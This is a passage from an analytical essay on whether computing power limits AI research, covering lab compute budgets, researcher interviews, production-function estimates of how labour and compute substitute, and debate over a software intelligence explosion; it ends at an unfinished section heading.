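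Reinforcement learning is also the clearest case in which a small trial might fail completely. If a model solves one problem in ten, a thousand attempts give it about a hundred successes to learn from. If it solves one in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly give it none, and training has nothing to strengthen. Forethought therefore suspects that this kind of training, which produced the reasoning models of recent years, works badly or not at all below a certain scale, though nobody has measured how its benefits grow with compute. Researchers can partly avoid this by giving small models easier problems, but they must then assume that what works for easy problems also works for hard ones.

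Good ideas of this kind become easier to recognise as computers improve. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Someone who then built one badly might make it only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, but would still notice the improvement. A single careless trial on a large computer could replace the hundreds of careful trials needed on a small one. This supports Moravec's view, but simply counting trials leaves it out, because a discovery may take fewer trials as each trial gets larger.

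Somebody still has to test an idea at large scale, and few laboratories would spend heavily on one that had failed every small test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse but very large ones better. Multi-query attention is close to an example, since it reduced training efficiency in both models that Sanderson and colleagues tested. Developers adopted it anyway because it lets a model write about 12 times as fast, which they could work out from how much memory it saves. If a method had no such separate argument in its favour, developers would probably drop it after the first small trial.

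## Computing power as a scarce resource in AI laboratories

To test a doubtful idea at large scale, a laboratory has to take chips from other work. The experimentation reply assumes that researchers get faster machines as computing becomes cheaper, and this has happened at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. With a million H100s, a company could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Yet researchers from such companies have named compute as the main obstacle to faster progress.

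### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and fourfold again in 2025. Falling prices account for a fairly small part of this growth. Performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), or 1.49 if Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips is right. At those rates, a laboratory with a fixed budget would need three and a half to just over five years to get the increase that OpenAI got in one. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips contributed 19% to 29% of OpenAI's growth, and bigger budgets contributed the rest.

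Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that spending on compute has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Researchers gained computing power mostly because funders were willing to pay for more machines. When AI budgets shrank before 1990, the typical program gained no computing power even though computers got cheaper. If investors lost interest again, computer prices would presumably keep falling, but researchers' computing power would grow far more slowly than it has since 2023.

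A laboratory that quadruples its compute in a year can still end up with fewer trials per researcher. Barnett's estimates imply that the compute used for a successful innovation grows roughly as the 0.58 power of a laboratory's total compute. With four times the compute, the laboratory would therefore run trials 2.2 times as large and could run 1.8 times as many. If it also doubled its research staff that year, each researcher could run about a tenth fewer trials than before.

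The largest training runs use about 4.5 times as much compute each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If trials have to grow as fast, the laboratory could run slightly fewer of them each year, whatever happened to its staff. Researchers can therefore feel shorter of compute, as Moravec did with his robot cart, even as it becomes cheaper and more abundant.

### Experiments, training runs and customers

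AI companies use compute to run experiments, to train the models they release, and to serve customers (inference). The best-known estimate of how a company divides its compute is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown to investors, gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Together with training, that would bring spending on research and development (R&D) compute to $5 billion.

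Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about 10% of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of these models to train.

Several of these figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, R&D comes to $6 billion, and the final training runs account for 8% of it. If it spent only $1 billion on research compute, their share is 12%. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The highest values give a cost of $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D total. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections.

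Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

Trials of new methods account for only part of the 80% or 90% of R&D compute that AI companies spend on work other than final training runs. The rest includes generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never release. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending rather than computation, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run. If final training runs keep the chips twice as busy, OpenAI's accounted for about 18% of its R&D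 computation but less than 10% of the spending.

Forecasters who look only at the largest training runs can easily miss growth in the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

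Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. The newest figures for a leading laboratory come from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D. The table compares this with Epoch AI's breakdown of earlier spending at Anthropic and the two Chinese companies, and with Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI.

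| Company and period | Spending on compute | Share used to serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | less than a third |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $180 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | 5% |

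The customers' share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, so there is no general trend of customers crowding out research. The change at Anthropic may partly reflect accounting, since the 2025 figures come from press reports of the company's projections. Both companies increased their spending on R&D compute, and Anthropic spent more on it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Serving customers still takes compute away from researchers. If OpenAI had divided its compute in 2025 as it did in 2024, R&D would have received about $12 billion of compute instead of about $9 billion. But without customers the company would have had less revenue, and probably less money from investors, so researchers might not have gained anything.

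Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect that training and inference will take similar amounts of compute. A developer can use more compute in training to get a model that needs less to run, or use less in training and let the model do more calculation for each answer. If a 1% increase in training compute always cut inference compute by 1%, the total would be lowest when the two were equal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company's models produced about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models of that time on roughly 10 trillion tokens, with each token taking about three times as much compute as in inference, so the two totals were close. On this argument, a company that gains customers should also train its models for longer. The argument applies to training the models that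 customers use, and doesn't address how much compute a company should use to look for better methods.

### What researchers say about compute

The most direct evidence that researchers lack compute comes from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and enough compute to run the copies. The compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

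Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would then become the main constraint. They estimated that AI would progress 2 to 20 times as fast, even though the company would have 900 times as much mental labour.

The question made that answer likely, because a company with 900 times as much of one input will probably be held back by something else, whether or not compute is the main constraint today. Only one of the five researchers is reported as saying that compute already limited experiments, because there was a backlog of tasks waiting to run. Forethought acknowledged that it found the researchers through professional contacts and that they probably represented people who expected fast progress.

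In interviews, researchers said that small experiments usually take longer to program than to run, so faster programming would let them test many more ideas with little compute. Compute limits large experiments, and people have usually removed most of the errors from these at smaller scales first. One researcher also thought that a lack of skilled people was a bigger obstacle than compute to adapting a finished model to a special purpose, which takes little compute.

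*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes a similar division of time. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industrial laboratories. All eight said programming and debugging were time-consuming. One guessed debugging took 70% of the time spent on coding, and another had spent at least a month programming different versions of sparse attention. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but it was a serious job for those who worked on large ones. One of the latter kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training runs waiting for a place on the company's computers.

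Three of Owen's eight participants said that a lack of compute could slow the automation of research. They meant that AI agents might need a lot of compute, and that a laboratory might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models. Owen had asked them what might stop AI from doing their work, so their answers are weaker evidence about the present shortage than they may seem.

Both sets of interviews date from 2024. AI systems can now write large programs, which should reduce the time researchers need to program small experiments, the main constraint on running them. If researchers used to spend a week programming an experiment that ran for a day, and can now program it in a day, they will want to run several times as many. Compute could then become the main constraint, even though the company has more of it than before, because programming time limits researchers less.

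Researchers' complaints may also reflect how laboratories distribute compute. Researchers do not normally pay for the chips their experiments use, so almost any experiment with some chance of success looks worth running. The company has to ration its chips some other way, such as through a queue or a manager's decision. There would be a queue even if the company had bought the right number of chips.

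Companies' spending is better evidence, because they lose money if they are wrong. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on its whole staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much in the first half of that year. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres. These companies evidently think more compute is worth a great deal of money.

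The amount a company will pay for computing power does not show how much faster it will make discoveries, because a lead of a few months may be worth billions of dollars in a competitive market. A sensible company also keeps hiring people and buying chips until another dollar spent on either would bring the same benefit, at which point its managers could truthfully say that both talent and computing power hold them back.

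Surveys cover more people than the interviews do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of the participating experts thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. This supports Moravec's view that compute matters. But nearly half expected a smaller increase, and even a doubling is modest for an unlimited supply. The experts may have expected researchers to run out of good ideas or data, or they may have found unlimited computing power hard to imagine. They also answered before GPT-3 showed how much a very large language model could do.

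CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed researchers and got answers that fit the sceptics' view better. The researchers were more likely to name talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success. They were also more likely to say they would spend extra money on talent, and that a lack of talent limited which projects they pursued. When they rejected a project, they blamed a lack of data more often than a lack of compute.

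Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita, who co-authored the survey, discussed it in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They had wanted to ask researchers directly what constrains their choice of work. This is a good way to learn which constraints people notice, but it can miss those they have got used to. A researcher who gave up on training large language models years ago, because no university could afford it, may now consider only projects that fit on a few chips, and so seldom reject one for lack of compute. Moravec complained of much the same habit in 1976.

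The answers also predate most of the spending described above, since the results were presented at a conference in early 2024. CSET's respondents came from the field as a whole, whereas Forethought interviewed people from a few leading companies. The typical AI researcher may well be short of skilled colleagues while a researcher at OpenAI is short of chips.

### Rich and poor laboratories

If compute limits discovery, laboratories with more of it should make more discoveries. The leading American companies differ too little in compute to test this well. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from 615,000 H100 equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's laboratory in between. The uncertainty is so large that Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

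The gap between countries is much larger. In the periods that Denain and Wu studied, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Yet MiniMax and Z.ai each used most of their R&D compute for purposes other than the models they sell. Even a laboratory with little compute apparently finds it worthwhile to experiment, or at least to generate data and train models that it doesn't release.

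Companies that are behind can also save compute by learning from others' experiments. They read publications, hear rumours, or train models on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A company that copies successful methods can skip many failed trials, so it probably spends a larger share of its compute on final training runs.

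MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share of 12.3% does not. Even MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them. Three companies are too few to show how much copying saves.

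Copying makes the effect of unequal compute harder to see. If MiniMax releases a good model a few months after its richer rivals, it may have benefited from trials that they paid for. The release does not show that MiniMax could have found the methods by itself with a thirty-fifth of the compute. The gap between two laboratories' models is therefore a poor measure of how much compute matters for discovery.

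Universities have the least money, but they may be less short of compute than people assume. In CSET's survey, academics spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware. The two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would prevent them from making meaningful contributions in future. A survey of the whole field mainly compares universities with ordinary companies rather than with OpenAI or Google, and most companies that do AI research have nowhere near a million H100s.

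Rough prices show which experiments a university can afford. An H100 usually costs $2 an hour to rent, according to Epoch AI. At that price, it would cost about $1,200 to repeat the experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's steeper curve, which took three days on eight GPUs. The much larger Chinchilla experiments would cost over $200,000 if the H100s ran at a quarter of full speed. A university group could do the first kind every month, but the second would probably use up a whole grant. The leading companies have moved on to much larger experiments since 2022.

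Rich companies have more engineers and data than universities, as well as more computing power, and they hire many of the best researchers away from universities. Comparing the two groups' publications therefore would not show how many discoveries universities miss for lack of computing power. If OpenAI discovers more than a university department does, computing power may be only part of the reason.

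AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, suggested a better test in *Research topic*. Researchers could look for an application whose hardware stayed about the same for years and then suddenly improved, and see how its performance changed. AI Impacts expected such cases to be hard to find and interpret, since better hardware also makes existing programs perform better. It thought interviewing researchers would be cheaper and more useful.

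A public computing centre without enough chips for every applicant would offer a cleaner comparison. Its managers could choose by lottery among equally good proposals, and researchers could later compare what the winners and losers discovered. Because chance decided who got the chips, a difference in discoveries would be good evidence of what the computing power contributed. The difference could still overstate the benefit to the field, because some winners would only have published discoveries that a losing applicant would have made a few months later.

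## How far researchers and computers can replace each other

A lottery for chips would show how much extra computing power helps when the number of researchers stays the same. Moravec's argument depends on this effect being large. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper but researchers cannot think of enough things to test, they waste most of the benefit. Moravec considered the trade-off between people and machines in the simple model he sent to Hanson in 1998.

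### Fewer researchers with bigger machines

In Moravec's model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a fully supported workstation, which runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. Computing prices halve every year, so a thousand researchers with one workstation each succeed in year 20, when each workstation reaches the necessary 100 million MIPS. Moravec then supposed that the funders fired most of the researchers and gave the rest bigger computers.

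| Researchers | Yearly spending on each one's computer | Speed in the first year (MIPS) | Year of success | Total years of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 200 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 800 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 10,000 | 14 | 140 |

Moravec redistributes only the $100 million a year spent on hardware, not the salaries saved by firing people. Including those salaries would let ten researchers spend $19.9 million each instead of $10 million, but when prices halve every year, doubling the money brings success forward by only one year.

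Moravec's dates depend on the smaller teams still making all the necessary discoveries. The last column of the table multiplies researchers by years, and it shows that ten people would have to do in 140 person-years what the thousand did in 20,000. Moravec doubted that they could. He reasoned that hundreds of thousands of workers had contributed to information technology, many of them by luck, and that fewer people would have fewer chances to be lucky.

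Yet in any given year the ten researchers have as much total computing power as the thousand would have had, so they could run as many trials of the same size. But they have too few people to think of the trials, program them and notice odd results. The number of researchers can therefore limit progress, even in a model he built to express his intuition about computer power.

Hanson replied that Moravec needed a "production function", the economist's term for a formula that gives output from inputs. Here the output would be the rate of successful trials, and the inputs would be the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. A funder who also knew how many trials the search required could work out the best research plan. Hanson pointed out that if large workforces were as efficient per person as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions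 of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Adding a million newcomers would be a poor way to speed up discovery, because they would repeat one another's work and many experiments make sense only after someone has seen the results of earlier ones. Later models allow for this with an exponent, λ, of at most 1, so that doubling research effort multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes discovery only 41% faster.

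### A formula with two ceilings

Economists who study AI research often use this production function:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, C is research compute and L is research labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The number r describes how easily one input can replace the other. Y, C and L are relative to their present values, so each starts at 1.

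The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about 1/(1 − r)%. When r is 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes. When r is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes C^a · L^(1−a), so every tenfold increase in compute brings the same proportional gain. When r is negative, the inputs are complements. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

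Suppose a is 0.5 and r is −0.2, which makes the elasticity 0.83, and compute stays at 1 while the number of researchers, L, grows. Because r is negative, L^r falls from 1 to 0.63 with ten times as many researchers and to 0.25 with a thousand times as many. As L grows without limit, L^r approaches 0 and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so adding researchers alone could never make progress more than 32 times as fast.

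The speedup has the same ceiling if the number of researchers stays at 1 and compute grows without limit, since the two inputs have equal weight. This matters for Moravec's claim because, with a fixed staff, the formula gives only a 28-fold speedup for the whole hundred-million-fold increase in computer power that he thought AI needed. The first hundredfold increase alone gives a sixfold speedup.

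| Increase in one input, with the other fixed | Speedup if r = 0 | Speedup if r = −0.2 | Speedup if r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Assuming equal weights is convenient but probably understates the importance of compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain how to infer the weights from spending. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models, which would make *a*, the weight on compute, about two-thirds.

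With r still at −0.2, unlimited researchers could then speed up progress at most 7.6-fold, and unlimited compute at most 243-fold. For MiniMax, which spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, the limits would be 4.2-fold and 1,024-fold. These spending shares are rough, since spending on R&D compute also covers things other than experiments.

One researcher's guess fits the higher weight for compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". At r = −0.2, the formula gives a factor of 4.1 when a is two-thirds and 2.8 when a is one-half. If the higher weight is right, cheap compute can keep helping a fixed staff for a long time, as Moravec's argument requires, but a laboratory that adds researchers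 without adding compute will soon gain very little.

### Two answers from the same data

Nearly everything in these calculations depends on r, and few people have tried to measure it for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy many more computers when computers become cheaper relative to wages. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute, and estimated the elasticity from the slope of that relationship.

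The slope, which estimates the elasticity of substitution, was 2.58, making compute and labour good substitutes. It corresponds to an r of about 0.6, with no ceiling. But this calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful at all times, even though the models that researchers want to improve have become enormously larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated it, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more frontier-sized experiments.

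Sampling error does not explain the disagreement. Even with an allowance for errors in the data, the standard errors are 0.66 and 0.42, so the estimates are on opposite sides of 1, each at least about two standard errors away.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is then log 100 / log 10, or 2. Now suppose that the largest models also became 100 times bigger, so an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, even though they have become more expensive relative to wages, so the elasticity between experiments and researchers is 0.

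An intermediate assumption is that the size of decisive trials grows as the 0.58 power of a laboratory's compute, the rate that Barnett's estimates imply. In the example, each trial would then be about 14 times larger and cost 1.4 times as much, yet the laboratory would run seven times as many per researcher. No positive elasticity of substitution can explain why it would buy more of something that had become more expensive relative to wages. Something other than prices must have changed, such as investors' enthusiasm or the company's confidence that experiments would be worthwhile. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this kind of bias, which affects both of their estimates.

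The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Reliable wage figures come from DeepMind's accounts and three years of OpenAI's. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. In years when a company released no major model, they assumed that it used as much training compute as the year before.

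Research compute is the roughest figure. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect their results, because their method depends only on changes. But the ratio seems to change, since OpenAI apparently trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while its R&D budget grew. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which is the quantity they set out to study in the second calculation.

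Whitfill and Wu argued that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed completely. This is a fair reason to distrust the higher estimate and the claim that compute and labour are good substitutes, but it does not make the lower estimate reliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which the two later wrote with Cunningham, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

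### Would compute hold back AI researchers?

Most people who now argue about r want to know whether AI systems could cause a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software. The better software provides more and better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware. Researchers become abundant while compute stays scarce, which is the reverse of the situation Moravec asked about.

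Whitfill and Wu worked out when such an explosion is possible. They assumed that software quality, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · Y^λ,

where Y is research effort from the production function, θ is a constant, and φ measures how past progress affects the next discovery. With an elasticity below 1 and fixed compute, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can explode only if φ is greater than 1. In that case a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the condition is only that φ + λ exceeds 1.

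Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the case for optimism about AI progress with limited compute. It responds to an Epoch AI article whose writers knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. They borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson calculated that at this value, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4, unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only sixfold. He had heard of other economic estimates of r from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and about 100 times.

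Davidson objected that economists measured these values where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of two or so, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the formula, with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41% if r is 0 and by 38% if r is −0.4. That difference would be hard to detect among the other influences on a factory's output, but with a millionfold increase in researchers, the same two values give speedups of 1,000 and 5.6.

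He also objected that the factory studies measure the number of workers but not how clever or quick they are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and the median guess was six times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly criticises models that add all research labour into one quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Moravec made the same point when he wrote that the ten surviving researchers should be the best ones.

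Smarter researchers are a good reason to expect more from AI labour than from extra staff, but compute still limits what they can achieve. In the formula, a sixfold improvement in everybody's ability counts as more L, so it brings the laboratory closer to that limit. Davidson's point helps his case only if better researchers also get more out of each experiment, which is plausible but a separate claim.

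A different argument is that researchers need compute to run experiments, and if new algorithms make training twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Research labor and the number of experiments would then both grow during an intelligence explosion, so a ceiling that assumes one of them is fixed would no longer apply.

The reply is that researchers need experiments near the scale of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu assumed this in their frontier calculation, in which better algorithms make the experiments and the largest models more powerful by the same factor, so a laboratory can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. The debate probably depends mainly on whether experiments must be this large. AI researchers can find most of what they need on existing hardware if small experiments remain informative as the best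 models improve, but not if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that the world can now run fewer frontier-sized experiments than it could ten years ago. This is a good argument against the extreme view. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had not. Also, if most measured gains come from scale-dependent improvements such as the transformer, progress could look steady even when researchers find nothing new, because those gains keep growing as models get larger.

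Davidson's remaining arguments are more speculative. He suggested that AI researchers could switch to whichever approach needs the least compute, such as smaller experiments, better experimental design, or software that makes existing models more useful. Economies seem to adapt to whatever is plentiful over long periods, and he thought fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. They might, but they would have to find out which new methods work, partly by running experiments.

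He also considered a maximum speedup below tenfold implausible. But the lowest guesses from AI company employees interviewed in 2024 imply a maximum speedup of about twofold. The employees guessed that 900 times as much mental labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which, with equal weights, corresponds to values of r from about −1 to −0.07. The comparison is rough because the interviewers also assumed that compute would keep growing.

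Davidson concluded that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he argued, compute would matter little early in an explosion but a great deal once AI labour had grown 100,000-fold. The early effect is larger than this suggests, since a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32-fold if r is 0 but only tenfold if r is −0.2. He gave a 10–40% chance that, despite limits on compute, better software alone would at some point raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

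### What chess tests show about returns

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a related measure, the returns to research. Returns of 1 mean that each doubling of research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. If AI systems supply the effort and nothing else limits them, progress accelerates explosively when returns are above 1 and gradually slows when they are below 1.

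The best data came from Stockfish, the chess program. Its developers record how much each accepted change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time. It measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The estimated returns were about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were above 1, but each rests on a single average growth rate.

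This result matters more for Moravec's argument than for the debate about intelligence explosions, because the input is the number of tests. At returns of 0.83, ten times as many tests eventually make Stockfish almost seven times as efficient. Running more tests therefore seems to be very productive in chess, where a computer can judge every change by playing games. But people also had to propose the changes, and if the number of proposals grew along with the number of tests, the estimate attributes the effect of both to the tests.

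Epoch AI's model assumes that progress comes only from mental labour, but Epoch warned that experiments probably matter as well. Like Shulman, it suggested that better hardware may help researchers find better algorithms. If so, returns measured while computers were improving would overstate the returns to research on a fixed stock of chips.

Tadepalli's newer model does not resolve this problem. It separates growth in the share of research tasks that AI systems can do from growth in the amount of work they do per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to be fast enough, and it occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli set the elasticity at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and found that knowing it exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

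The elasticity in this model describes how well research tasks can replace one another, and "compute" means the chips that run the AI researchers. Tadepalli says the model does not cover a shortage of compute for experiments. The 49% is therefore an estimate for a world in which AI researchers always have enough chips to test their ideas, and the 2% does not show that limits on compute hardly matter.

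### Good judgment as a substitute for chips

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this can save on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, a person or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but wrote no code. The same separate AI system always programmed and ran the experiments, using one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, so that differences in programming skill would not be mistaken for differences in experimental skill.

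The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours of compute to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it reached the same scores with less than half the compute.

This is the most direct evidence so far that research skill can replace compute, though only in very small experiments. At $2 an hour, 40 hours on an H100 cost $80 and are enough for less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's training. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. An AI model that wastes few experiments on such tasks may be no better than a person at guessing which ideas will work in a model a million times larger.

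There are also signs of a limit. From December 2025, the compute multipliers of the leading models doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only about every 15 months and did not accelerate. The models quickly got better at matching an expert's result with less compute, but improved much more slowly at exceeding it. Since the compute budget was fixed, this is roughly what we would expect if skill and compute are complements, although the tasks may also get harder at higher scores.

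Jaffe and Sherburn point out that their multiplier applies to time on one chip, which differs from having more chips. Doubling the number of chips lets a researcher run more experiments in each round, but not learn from more rounds of results, as doubling the time would. This complicates Moravec's argument, because cheaper computing in his day mostly meant faster machines, which shortened the wait between trials. Laboratories now get much of their extra compute by buying more chips, which help less when researchers must see one result before planning the next experiment.

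### Measuring the trade-off directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieves. Random assignment would solve the main problem with Whitfill and Wu's data, because investors' enthusiasm could not affect both the number of researchers and the number of chips. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of people.

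A survey would be cheaper still. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Their answers would help estimate a, the weight of compute, but would barely help estimate r, because a manager would have to distinguish a gain of 41% from one of 38% to show whether there is a ceiling. The survey should instead ask about a hundredfold increase, which would multiply progress by 10 without a ceiling and by 3.9 with one, though few managers have any experience to base such a guess on.

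The randomised experiments need large differences for the same reason. The best argument for using AI labour in them is that a company can easily give one team a hundred times as many copies of a model as another for a week, which it cannot do with people.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such experiments are unlikely to settle much soon. According to the post, AI systems of the next year or two probably cannot carry out the whole cycle of research by themselves. The parts they cannot do would cause diminishing returns from extra AI labour, and the results would not show how a more capable system would fare. This is a reasonable worry about forecasts of an explosion, but it matters less for the narrower question of how much human researchers gain from extra compute, which a company could test now.

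Using existing figures, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI ability raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor on this index. Recent experience suggested a productivity increase of about 9% per point, and they thought the true figure was probably lower but rising. They listed the need for more experimental compute among the best reasons to doubt that an acceleration would last.

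### When chips can also be researchers

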